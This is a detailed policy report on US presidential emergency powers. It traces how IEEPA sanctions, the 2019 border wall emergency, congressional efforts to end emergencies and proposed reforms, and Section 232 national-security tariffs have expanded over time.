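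Attorney General John Ashcroft had asked for this power so that the government could take terrorists' money. The government has apparently never used it against Al Qaeda and has relied on ordinary forfeiture procedures instead. The only known use came on 20 March 2003, when George W. Bush confiscated Iraqi government property at the start of the Iraq War. Most of the money, about $1.9 billion, went to reconstruction and to running Iraqi ministries. The text plainly allowed this, since it covers countries as well as terrorist groups, but Ashcroft had emphasised its use against terrorists.

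Two other additions made it harder for targets to defend themselves. The government may block property while it is still investigating. If someone challenges a decision in court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side. A House committee described these changes as clarifying what the government already did.

Targets of sanctions may be told little about why they were chosen. The Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, and over the next four years gave it only one document explaining why. In 2012 an appeals court observed that such a sanctions designation "indefinitely renders a domestic organization financially defunct". It held that the Treasury had violated the charity's right to due process by failing to give it proper notice or an unclassified summary of the secret evidence. But the charity lost on this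 point because the judges were confident that better procedures would not have changed the Treasury's decision.

### A limit that held: films, news and TikTok

From the start, IEEPA exempted personal communications that transferred nothing of value. In 1988 Congress added an exemption for "informational materials", and in 1994 it updated the list of what counts. A president may not "directly or indirectly" regulate or ban the exchange of materials such as publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds. The exemption does not cover material that the government controls under certain other laws, such as export rules on weapons proliferation.

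Courts have sometimes read the exemption narrowly. One appeals court upheld the conviction of a defendant who marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian buyers, accepting a Treasury rule that protects only material already complete when the deal is made. Another court allowed the prosecution of a man who spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea, leaving a jury to decide whether the speech was part of a plan to evade sanctions.

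The exemption proved stronger in 2020. On 6 August Trump used the technology supply chain emergency of 2019 to issue orders against TikTok, a video-sharing app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The Commerce Department then listed the banned transactions, which included offering TikTok in app stores. It said the bans limited dealings between businesses and left users free to communicate.

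A group of TikTok users sued in Pennsylvania, and the company sued in Washington. Judges in both cases found that TikTok videos resembled the films, photographs and artworks on the exempt list. The Pennsylvania court held that a ban that stopped the app from working would indirectly regulate those videos, even if the ban applied only to businesses. The Washington court concluded that the government wanted to reduce the number of American users "to zero".

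The government also argued that personal messages on TikTok fell outside the older exemption for communications because they had economic value to the company. The Washington court rejected this argument because every phone company and publisher gains something from its customers, so on that reading the exemption would protect almost nothing. A California court also blocked the WeChat restrictions, but on free speech grounds.

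All three rulings were preliminary. Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided the cases, and the 2019 emergency remained in force. Still, within months the exemption had stopped a president from using IEEPA in a way he had publicly committed to. One likely reason is that it lists what it protects. A judge can compare a video with a film without deciding how dangerous China is, whereas a challenge to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" would require the court to second-guess the president on foreign policy.

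### What Congress has approved

The best argument against calling this drift is that Congress wanted much of it. In 1986 it directed Reagan to use IEEPA powers to help Haiti recover money that its former ruler, Jean-Claude Duvalier, had allegedly stolen, and it waived the need for an emergency. Many later laws follow the same pattern. In 2018, for example, Congress ordered the president to use "all powers granted" by IEEPA to block the property of certain people in Nicaragua. Members of Congress have also endorsed emergency orders after the fact, including one from 2005 against people who spread weapons of mass destruction.

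Even critics of emergency powers have often left IEEPA alone. Several bills to put time limits on national emergencies specifically exclude it. In 2023 a few House members introduced resolutions to end five IEEPA emergencies, the first such attempt, and the House passed none of them. One concerned the Iraq emergency, whose substantive provisions Obama had ended nine years earlier. This suggests that indifference in Congress has kept some emergencies in force as much as the president's veto has.

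Presidents have also used IEEPA to get ahead of Congress. When Reagan declared the South African emergency in September 1985, Congress was close to passing a sanctions bill. Reagan opposed the bill, saying it would hurt the people it was supposed to help, but reporters noticed that his order was very similar. Congress passed a sanctions law anyway the following year.

A law that orders sanctions on officials in Nicaragua is weak evidence that members of Congress also support sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The laws that waive an emergency declaration also weaken the case for the present system, since they show that Congress can authorise sanctions without one. Congress could also give presidents ordinary authority to keep property frozen after an emergency ends, which would remove a major reason for renewing emergencies indefinitely.

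Goitein (2022), in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, proposed requiring Congress to approve IEEPA emergencies while letting it vote on many sanctions programmes as a single package. That would answer the objection that members have no time for dozens of separate votes each year, although Congress could also end up approving an outdated emergency along with the rest. She did not think approval votes would be enough, and also called for due process protections for Americans affected by sanctions and a broader exception for humanitarian aid.

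## The 2019 border wall emergency and why Congress could not end it

In February 2019 Donald Trump declared a national emergency to pay for barriers on the Mexican border that Congress had refused to fund. Twice that year majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress did not override him. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, calls him the first president since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to declare an emergency expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute.

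### The money Congress refused

Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall. Congress refused, and the dispute shut down part of the federal government for 35 days, from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019. The compromise that followed gave him $1.375 billion for fencing in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. He signed it on 15 February and declared the emergency the same day.

The proclamation described "a border security and humanitarian crisis", and there was some evidence for one. More families were arriving, and the number of people Border Patrol agents caught crossing from Mexico more than doubled in the 2019 fiscal year. But the 2018 total, about 400,000, was only a quarter of the number in 2000. Trump weakened his own case when he announced the emergency by saying "I didn't need to do this" and that he could have built the wall over a longer period.

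The White House planned to spend about $8.1 billion from four sources, only one of which required an emergency.

| Source | Planned amount | Did it need an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| The new appropriation for fencing | $1.375 billion | No |
| Treasury Forfeiture Fund, which holds the proceeds of seized property | $601 million | No |
| Defense Department support against drug smuggling (10 U.S.C. 284) | Up to $2.5 billion | No |
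| Military construction (10 U.S.C. 2808) | Up to $3.6 billion | Yes |

Section 284 lets the Pentagon build fences and roads across smuggling routes when another agency asks for help. The account for this work held too little money, so the Pentagon moved $1 billion into it in March 2019 and $1.5 billion in May. It relied on a clause in the yearly defence spending law that allows such transfers for "unforeseen military requirements", but never for an item Congress has denied. In early 2020 it moved another $3.8 billion in much the same way.

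Section 2808 applies only in a declared war or a national emergency "that requires use of the armed forces". The defence secretary may then take money from other military construction and spend it on projects needed to support those forces. In September 2019 the secretary, Mark Esper, approved 11 barrier projects covering about 175 miles. To pay for them, he postponed 127 military construction projects at bases in the United States and abroad.

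Earlier presidents had used section 2808 mainly for bases overseas during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so using it to pay for a border wall was a clear drift in purpose. At the 2024 Senate hearing where Goitein also testified, Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy group, said that no earlier president seemed to have imagined using emergency powers for "an end run around Congress in a budget fight". By 2020, though, the Pentagon had moved more money to the wall through the drug-smuggling account than through section 2808, and ending the emergency would not have stopped the transfers through that account.

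### Two resolutions and two vetoes

Eleven days after Trump declared the emergency, the House passed a resolution to end it. Twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass it in the Senate, and on 15 March Trump vetoed it, the first veto of his presidency. Democrats brought a second resolution in September, because both houses treat the NEA's six-month review as a new chance to vote. Trump vetoed that one on 15 October.

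On an override, the house that first passed the measure votes first, and if the attempt fails there the other house never votes.

| 2019 vote | For and against | Two thirds of those voting | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 26 February | 245–182 | 285 | 40 |
| Senate, 14 March | 59–41 | 67 | 8 |
| House override attempt, 26 March | 248–181 | 286 | 38 |
| Senate, 25 September | 54–41 | 64 | 10 |
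| House, 27 September | 236–174 | 274 | 38 |
| Senate override attempt, 17 October | 53–36 | 60 | 7 |

Under the rules before *Chadha*, the emergency would have ended on 14 March 2019, less than a month after it began, but it lasted almost two years.

### The lawsuits

El Paso County in Texas and a local human rights group sued. The county argued that the emergency had damaged its reputation and that the government had taken $20 million for the wall from a project at Fort Bliss, the nearby army base. In October 2019 Judge David Briones ruled for them, holding that Congress had set a specific sum for the wall and that the president could not use a general power to increase it. In December he blocked the military construction spending on the wall nationwide.

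An appeals court suspended his order a month later. In December 2020 it ruled 2–1 that neither the county nor the group had standing, the right to sue that comes from suffering a harm a court can remedy. It ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the spending was lawful.

The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, had more success showing harm because its members used the land where the government wanted to build. In May and June 2019, Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked the transfers into the drug-smuggling account. He found that the need for a wall was not unforeseen and that Congress had already denied the money.

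On 26 July 2019 the Supreme Court suspended this order by five votes to four. In a single paragraph of reasoning, the Court said the government had sufficiently shown that the Sierra Club had no "cause of action", meaning that no law entitled the group to enforce the limits on transfers. The Pentagon could now sign contracts and build, although the Court had not said that the transfers were legal.

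An appeals court ruled against the transfers in June 2020, but construction continued because the Supreme Court voted five to four in July, as it had before, to leave in place its suspension of the trial court's order blocking the work. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that letting construction continue might in effect settle the case. In October the appeals court also ruled against the section 2808 projects, holding that they were neither military construction nor necessary to support troops. That ruling did not stop the work either.

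The House of Representatives also sued, alleging that the administration was spending money without an appropriation. An appeals court let part of that suit proceed in September 2020, which suggested that a house of Congress might have standing where a county did not.

Trump renewed the emergency on 15 January 2021. Joe Biden ended it five days later, on his first day in office, and paused construction. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear the Sierra Club's case but took it off the calendar. In July it ordered the lower courts' judgments on the transfers set aside because circumstances had changed. It also set aside the decision in the House's favour. The Sierra Club and a group of states settled with the government in 2023.

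The Pentagon returned $2.2 billion of the military construction money to postponed projects, which suggests that much of the rest was already spent or committed. None of the rulings against the government depended on whether the emergency was real, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could use section 2808 to pay for a border wall.

### The border emergency of 2025

Trump declared another border emergency on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He again described illegal immigration as an "invasion", The Spokesman-Review reported. The proclamation again invoked section 2808. *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president* (Lonsdorf, 2025) lists completing the wall among the policies he was using emergencies to pursue.

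The budget dispute that led to the first emergency soon ended. In July 2025 a Republican Congress provided about $46.5 billion for the wall through ordinary legislation, more than eight times what Trump had asked for in the 2018 dispute. Trump still renewed the emergency in January 2026.

By then the declaration also supported other policies. The renewal notice in the Federal Register covers three orders of 1 February 2025 concerning Canada, Mexico and China, which were the basis for the first IEEPA tariffs. According to the notice, each order either declared a new emergency or "expanded the scope" of the border emergency.

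### When a vote has worked

In 2005, Democratic congressman George Miller introduced the first resolution to end an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. George W. Bush had declared the emergency after Hurricane Katrina to suspend a law that guarantees local wage rates on federal building projects. Miller's resolution could have forced a vote, and some Republicans also objected to the suspension. Bush restored the wage law before any vote took place.

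Congress had more difficulty ending the COVID-19 emergency. The Senate voted to end it in March 2022, by 48 to 47, and again that November, by 62 to 36. Biden opposed both resolutions, and the Democratic House did not take them up. Republicans won the House that autumn, and on 1 February 2023 the House passed a new resolution by 229 to 197. The Senate passed it in March by 68 to 23, and Biden signed it on 10 April.

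The Senate passed the resolution with enough votes to override a veto, but the House fell 55 votes short of two thirds. The resolution became law only because Biden, who was about to end the emergency anyway, signed it.

### How the House stopped the clock

In 2025 senators began forcing votes on Trump's new emergencies, mostly the ones he used to impose tariffs. The same four Republicans supported both resolutions on Canada that year (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. Senate votes 50-46 to nullify Trump tariffs on Canada*, 2025), and a fifth joined them on the Brazil resolution (News From The States, *US House in bipartisan vote defies Trump*, 2026).

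| Date | Emergency | House or Senate | For and against | Short of two thirds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | Energy | Senate | 47–52 | Failed |
| 2 April 2025 | Canada | Senate | 51–48 | 15 |
| 30 April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | Senate | 49–49 | Failed |
| 28 October 2025 | Brazil | Senate | 52–48 | 15 |
| 29 October 2025 | Canada | Senate | 50–46 | 14 |
| 30 October 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | Senate | 51–47 | 15 |
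| 11 February 2026 | Canada | House | 219–211 | 68 |

House leaders avoided a vote for almost a year by changing how the House counted days. The NEA gives a committee 15 calendar days to act on a resolution before members can force it to the floor. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) describes how Republicans stopped that count. In March 2025 they passed a rule under which each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. A similar rule in April covered the worldwide tariffs until the end of September, and another extended that to 31 January 2026.

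Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls this a way of avoiding an unambiguous legal requirement, but the law is less clear than that, because the NEA lets either house vote for a different timetable and the Constitution lets each house make its own rules. The guaranteed vote, one of the few protections Congress kept after *Chadha*, therefore lasts only as long as a majority in each house wants it.

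In February 2026 the leadership lost that majority. Speaker Mike Johnson, at the White House's request, proposed to stop the clock again until 31 July, according to Axios' *GOP revolt opens up lane for votes on challenging Trump tariffs* (2026). The pause would have covered emergencies declared on four dates in 2025, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. Leaders held the vote open for almost 90 minutes, but three Republicans defected and the rule failed 214 to 217.

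The next day the House voted to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour and one Democrat against. Mascaro and Freking report that Trump threatened Republicans who voted against tariffs, saying they would face consequences at election time, including in primaries (*Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote*, 2026). The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee on 12 February, the last action listed in CongressDocket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2025). Eight days later the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs themselves.

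It is hard to tell from these votes how many members really opposed the emergencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* argues that many House Republicans disliked the tariffs but saw no reason to anger the president over a resolution he was certain to veto. If so, the two-thirds rule also discourages members from voting against him. But a certain veto can encourage such votes too, since members can protest without having to deal with the results. The threats and the effort to prevent a vote suggest that discouragement was the stronger effect in 2026.

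### Making silence end an emergency

The main reform proposals would require Congress to approve an emergency, whereas it now has to vote to stop one. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which senators introduced in 2019 after the wall declaration. Under the latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would end after 30 calendar days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

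The president would also need Congress to approve each emergency power he wanted to keep using and to renew the emergency every year. If Congress did not approve the emergency, he could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. The 30 days would start later if an attack or other emergency physically prevented Congress from meeting. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* explains that any member could force a vote and that senators could not block it by prolonging debate, a tactic known as a filibuster.

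The proposal is compatible with *Chadha* because an approval would be an ordinary law. To keep an emergency going, a president would need a majority in both houses instead of 34 senators. Stopping the clock on a vote would no longer help him either, because the emergency would expire without one.

Had the bill been law in 2019, the emergency would have expired on 17 March, because both houses had voted against it within 30 days. That was well before Esper approved any section 2808 projects, which depended on the emergency. The bill would not have stopped the transfers into the drug-smuggling account, which needed no emergency.

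The rule would constrain the president less when the president's party controls Congress. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations under the 2019 version, according to Aftergood (2019), *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*. A hostile majority in one house could also let a necessary emergency expire to win concessions on something else.

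Democratic congressman Steve Cohen's National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025 goes further in some ways. According to the text in Congress.wiki's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), it would limit emergency powers to the declared emergency and end every emergency it covers after five years. It would also bar presidents from using those powers to fund anything Congress had withheld money for since the events behind the declaration. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group POGO, recommends a similar ban. The wording might still cause disputes when Congress grants only part of what a president wants, as it did with Trump in 2019.

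Cohen's bill allows 20 days for approval but counts only days when each house is in session. The approval period could therefore last much longer than 30 calendar days, and House leaders could extend it by meeting less often. After the events of 2025, the fixed calendar limit in the ARTICLE ONE Act looks safer.

Both bills exempt emergencies that rely on IEEPA alone, and Cohen's also exempts those that add certain related laws, such as other sanctions statutes. Aftergood quotes a Senate report that explains the exemption as a way to preserve "the President's flexibility in deploying economic sanctions". The exemption was already large in 2019, when all but three of the 34 emergencies in force fell within it. Under both the original exemption and the 2026 version, a president who combined IEEPA with other emergency powers would still need approval.

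The exemption made more sense when presidents used IEEPA almost entirely for sanctions. The worldwide tariff emergency relied on IEEPA for its emergency powers, so it would probably have been exempt from the approval rule. The border emergency would have been subject to the rule because it invoked section 2808.

Support for reform has come from both parties, partly because each remembers a different president's emergencies. Rep. Chip Roy, the Republican sponsor of the 2026 bill, cites the pandemic in his office's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved the 2019 bill by voice vote, and a House committee approved another version in September 2024, but CongressDocket's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2023) shows no vote on that version by the full House. PolicySoup's *To provide for congressional approval of national emergency declarations* (2026)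 records that Roy and Cohen introduced the latest version on 20 August 2026 and that the House sent it to three committees.

No version has become law. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers, so a reform meant to free Congress from the two-thirds rule would probably need two thirds of each house to pass.

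## Section 232: how national security tariffs widened from oil to steel, cars and household goods

A president can tax imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act without declaring an emergency, so the bills to reform the National Emergencies Act would not change this power. For decades presidents used it almost entirely on oil imports. Since 2018 they have used it on steel, cars and kitchen cabinets, and in August 2026 the Commerce Department proposed adding brass musical instruments.

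### From a request to a tariff

Any federal department or "interested party", such as a manufacturer, can ask for an investigation, and the Commerce Secretary can start one without a request. Under the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*, as later amended, Commerce has 270 days to consult the Defense Department and report to the president. If it finds that the quantity or circumstances of the imports "threaten to impair the national security", the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do. He then has 15 days to act, and he must explain his decision to Congress in writing.

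The president can impose a tariff, a quota or a fee, or he can negotiate with exporting countries. If negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, the Act requires him to take whatever other action he thinks necessary or publish his reasons for taking none. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, points out in CSIS's *Section 232 Explained* that nobody faces a penalty for missing these deadlines.

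The Act does not define national security. It requires officials to consider defence needs and American industry's capacity to meet them, but also to recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security". They must consider unemployment and lost government revenue when imports displace American products. A factory closure can therefore count towards a security threat even if the factory never sold to the military.

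Some tariff laws limit how high a tariff can go or how long it can last, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but Section 232 sets neither limit. A Section 232 tariff also doesn't need yearly renewal, unlike a national emergency.

### Oil quotas, licence fees and the Algonquin case

The power dates from 1955, when Congress heard that imports were damaging industries the country might need for its defence. The witnesses came from coal and lead mining, and even from makers of precise laboratory scales. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976) recounts this history and how presidents used the power over the next twenty years.

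In 1959 Dwight Eisenhower set quotas on oil imports to encourage American companies to drill and refine more. Consumption grew faster than production, and the next three presidents all had to raise the quotas. In 1973 Richard Nixon began replacing them with licence fees, which started at 10.5 cents a barrel for crude oil.

Gerald Ford went further in January 1975. The Treasury, which then ran the investigations, took ten days to find that oil imports threatened national security. It held no public hearings because its secretary thought they would interfere with "national security interests". Ford added a fee of $1 a barrel, raised it to $2 in June and dropped it the following January.

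Eight states, their governors, ten utility companies and a congressman sued. An appeals court agreed that a power to "adjust" imports covered quotas but not fees. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 1976, reasoning that the law addressed dangerous "circumstances" as well as quantities, and that quotas would not always be the right response. Senator Eugene Millikin, one of the provision's sponsors, had also told the Senate in 1955 that the president could use tariffs and import taxes. Congress re-enacted the provision in 1958, 1962 and 1974, the last time after Nixon had introduced his fees. The move from quotas to fees is therefore poor evidence of drift.

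The Court thought Congress had not given away too much power, because Section 232 required an investigation and used the "narrower criterion" of national security. It contrasted this with an amendment Congress had dropped in 1962, which would have let the president raise any import duty he liked in the "national interest". The justices called their holding "limited" and warned that it did not approve every action with "even a remote impact on imports".

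For a long time, investigations restrained presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) counts 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995. Only eight found a threat, seven involving oil and one involving machine tools. Just two investigations took place over the next 22 years. Commerce found a threat from oil imports in 1999, but the president took no action. In 2001 it examined iron ore and semi-finished steel at Congress's request and found no threat, reasoning that American producers could easily meet defence needs and that the imports came from reliable suppliers.

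### Steel, aluminum and the missed deadlines

In March 2018 Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminum. The Commerce Department had considered the health of both industries as well as military demand, and wanted their plants to run at about 80 per cent of capacity. Defense Secretary James Mattis agreed that unfairly traded imports harmed national security. But he told Commerce that the military needed only about 3 per cent of American steel and aluminum output, and that he worried about the effect on allies.

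Canada, Mexico and the European Union received temporary exemptions, which ended in June 2018. South Korea accepted a quota on its steel instead of the tariff. The tariffs became an important issue in the talks on a new trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026). American companies could request exclusions for particular products, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) reported granting 78,569 of them, more than twice as many as it had denied.

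In August 2018 Trump doubled the steel tariff on Turkey to 50 per cent. The two governments were disputing Turkey's detention of an American pastor, and Trump said when announcing the increase that relations were "not good at this time". In his formal proclamation, he instead justified it on the grounds that steel imports had not fallen enough and Turkey was a major exporter.

The importer Transpacific Steel sued, and the US Court of International Trade ruled in its favour in 2020, holding that Trump had acted after the statutory deadlines and had no rational basis for singling out Turkey. In July 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision, two to one. The majority held that the deadlines govern a president's first response to a finding and do not stop him from adjusting it later as part of a continuing plan. Judge Jimmie Reyna argued in dissent that this made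 the deadlines meaningless. The majority left for later cases whether a finding could become too old to justify new measures.

In January 2020, Trump extended the steel and aluminum tariffs to "derivatives", products made from those metals, including nails and cables. PrimeSource, a nail importer, won in the trade court because this extension also came after the deadlines. It lost on appeal in February 2023, when the Federal Circuit applied its *Transpacific* reasoning. Section 232 allows a president to act on an article "and its derivatives", and the judges accepted that he could add the derivatives later.

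The two rulings made the investigation much less important. A president can now raise a tariff or tax more products without asking Commerce for a new finding, as long as he presents the change as part of his response to the original threat. The White House's June 2026 proclamation, *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, still relies on the March 2018 findings for steel and aluminum.

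Joe Biden used this flexibility too. He kept the metal tariffs, and in 2023 he raised the rate on Russian aluminum to 200 per cent in response to the war in Ukraine. The increase was in effect a sanction against Russia, but its legal basis was a finding about the American aluminum industry.

### One sector after another

Trump expanded the tariffs soon after he returned to office. In March 2025 he ended every country's exemption from the metal tariffs, saying the exemptions undermined the tariffs' purpose. The table combines dates and rates from CSIS, the Congressional Research Service and the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*.

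| Imports | Date | Main rates |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminum | March 2025, raised in June | 25 per cent, then 50 |
| Cars, engines and car parts | Announced March 2025 | 25 per cent, later 15 for cars from Japan, South Korea and the EU |
| Copper | 1 August 2025 | 50 per cent on semi-finished products and some derivatives, none on refined copper |
| Timber, kitchen cabinets, bathroom vanities and other furniture | 14 October 2025 | 10 to 25 per cent |
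| Trucks and buses | 1 November 2025 | 25 per cent on trucks, 10 on buses |

Tariffs on some semiconductors and pharmaceuticals followed. On 6 August 2026 Trump announced that minimum import prices and tariffs for polysilicon, a material used in solar panels and chips, would take effect on 4 December, according to Miller & Company's *Briefings* (2026). A week later he imposed tariffs on drones and their parts, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts*.

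When Trump imposed the car tariff in 2025, he relied on a six-year-old finding from his first term. The Commerce Department had investigated car imports and reported in 2019 that they threatened national security, but Trump initially chose to negotiate. That December, Congress ordered his administration to publish the report within 30 days, but it did not do so, and Biden released the report in 2021.

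Commerce began 13 new investigations between March 2025 and June 2026. By the end of October 2026, at least 11 had found a threat to national security, compared with eight of the 24 cases before 1995. Commerce may be choosing cases it expects to support, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, in Trump's first term Commerce found no threat from vanadium imports and Trump rejected its finding on uranium, while nothing similar has happened in his second term.

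The differences in rates between countries are stronger evidence that the purpose has drifted. Britain negotiated a 25 per cent tariff on its steel and aluminum when most countries paid 50, and several allies obtained lower car tariffs through trade deals. A president could reasonably set lower tariffs for reliable suppliers, but that does not explain why Canada, which shares a land border with the United States and supplied about half of American aluminum imports in 2024, paid the full rate on its metals. The lower rates make more sense as concessions in trade negotiations.

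### How a trombone becomes a security matter

A tariff on metal can hurt American companies that make things from it. If an American manufacturer pays more for steel while a foreign competitor can ship the finished product untaxed, production may move abroad. Taxing derivatives (products made from the metal) prevents this, but it also raises costs for businesses that use those products, and they may ask for protection in turn.

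In 2025 the Commerce Department turned such requests into a regular procedure. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) ended the exclusions process, which had let companies ask for relief, and created an "inclusions" process for adding products. American producers and industry associations could apply during two-week windows in January, May and September (MSCI, *Industry Can Request Additional Metals Products Be Subject To Section 232*, 2025). Commerce posted the requests for two weeks of public comment and then took 60 days to consider them (Thompson Hine, *BIS Now Accepting Requests to Add Products to Section 232*, 2025).

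In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Adoption and Procedures of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Inclusions* (2025) added a first round of 407 product codes, covering goods from motorcycles to lawn mowers. Nobody had to show that imported lawn mowers themselves threatened national security, because the tariff rested on the findings about the steel and aluminum in them.

In April 2026 Trump abolished the inclusions process and let the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative add products jointly. He also exempted many goods in which the metals made up less than 15 per cent of the weight. But tariffs on derivatives applied to the full value of a product instead of only its metal content. The tariff on a $1,000 machine containing $200 of steel would have been $100 at the earlier rate of 50 per cent on the steel alone, but would be $250 at the new standard rate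 of 25 per cent on the full value.

In June, Trump extended the tariffs to steel racks and aluminum printing plates, but reduced the tariff on farm equipment because American farmers needed the equipment to produce food.

Commerce then proposed 14 more additions on 4 August 2026. *BIS Proposes Expansion of Section 232 Metals Tariffs to Additional Derivative Products* (Stang and Joshi, 2026) lists fire extinguishers, floor safes, tanker trailers and brass instruments among them. Most would face a 25 per cent tariff. Trailers used by farmers would generally face 15 per cent, and filled steel gas containers would face 50 per cent, charged only on the value of the container.

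The argument for a tariff on trombones starts with Trump's 2025 finding that copper imports threaten national security. Brass is mostly copper, so Commerce can treat a trombone made largely of brass as a copper derivative. According to Willson International's *U.S. Proposes Expanding Section 232 Tariffs to 14 Additional Products* (2026), Commerce said it was concerned that untaxed imports of such products could undermine the existing metal tariffs.

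Companies and the public had until 27 August to comment. Commerce asked how much metal the products contained, whether imports were large enough to undermine national security, and whether American factories could meet demand. The head of an American music trade association replied that the industry used negligible amounts of copper and brass, according to *特朗普向铜管乐器宣战，理由是威胁国家安全* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Most student instruments sold in the United States come from China and Southeast Asia, so a tariff would also raise costs for school bands.

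The trade association's objection works well against the claim that trombones affect the copper supply, but less well against the anti-avoidance argument, which considers all derivative products together. That argument could justify tariffs on almost any metal product. The 15 per cent weight threshold sets some limit, but Trump created it by proclamation and could remove it the same way.

Companies can still ask Commerce to open a full Section 232 investigation of a product. The shorter route may return for copper. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs*, reported in July that the department planned a new process for extending copper tariffs to more downstream goods.

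### Threats that led to negotiations

Not every finding has produced a tariff. In January 2026 Trump chose to negotiate over critical minerals rather than impose tariffs immediately, though Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 232 Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that he left other measures open. He made a similar choice on aircraft and jet engines that July.

Two more cases ended this way in October, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026). On 22 October Trump agreed with Commerce that imported wind turbines threatened national security. Commerce had cited radar interference, strain on the electrical grid and weaknesses that could let outsiders access equipment remotely. Trump ordered negotiations with exporting countries and a report within 180 days. On 28 October he gave the same instructions for robotics and industrial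 machinery, after Commerce had cited American dependence on imports and cybersecurity weaknesses.

Reinsch had suggested in July that the administration was beginning to recognise the limits of tariffs. American manufacturers need foreign machines and materials, so taxing these could weaken the industries the government wants to build up. This explanation fits the robotics decision well. But the robotics proclamation lets Trump return to tariffs or quotas, even before the 180 days end if talks fail. The car case suggests that such a threat can remain usable for years.

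### The case for broad wording

The best defence of Section 232 is that a country cannot judge its wartime needs by what its military buys in peacetime. Steel mills take years to build, and a war could cut off imports just as demand rises. Mills also need civilian customers to stay in business between wars. Mattis's figure of 3 per cent is therefore not enough to determine how much steelmaking the country should keep. Supporters of a flexible definition add that it lets the government respond quickly as threats change.

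This defence works better for some products than for others. Reinsch thinks officials could probably show a security connection for most of the goods Commerce has investigated since 2025, but he calls trucks and coal debatable and says kitchen cabinets "don't pass the laugh test".

Congress chose the broad wording, which covers economic welfare and so makes it hard to call a tariff unlawful simply because it protects jobs. Reinsch expects Section 232 tariffs to be the hardest of Trump's tariffs to defeat in court, partly because judges hesitate to overrule a president on national security. The drift is clearest in the range of targets, which has grown far beyond the oil imports that dominated the early cases. Presidents have also departed from the law's purpose by using the tariffs to punish Turkey or Russia, or to obtain trade concessions.

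Congress has given itself few ways to reject Section 232 measures. In 1980 it created a special procedure for doing so, but the procedure covers only measures on petroleum, and the president can veto the resolution. Members later tried to extend the procedure to all imports, without success. Some also asked whether Congress could use the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn agency rules, against the Commerce report behind the copper tariffs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the report was not a rule.

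## IEEPA tariffs, 2025 to 2026, and the laws that replaced them

Section 232 tariffs must follow an investigation and apply to particular products. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs faster and more broadly by treating IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports as a power to tax them, and within three months of taking office he had used it against nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. By the end of November Trump had rebuilt much of the programme, or proposed to, under other trade laws, including two that no president had previously used to impose a tariff.

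### From fentanyl to the trade deficit

Trump imposed the first tariffs through three orders on illegal drugs, signed on 1 February 2025. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the orders set tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 per cent on most Chinese imports. Trump delayed the Canadian and Mexican tariffs for a month after both governments promised stricter border enforcement. Soon after those tariffs took effect in March, he exempted goods that met the terms of the USMCA, the North American trade agreement. He also doubled the tariff on Chinese imports to 20 per cent.

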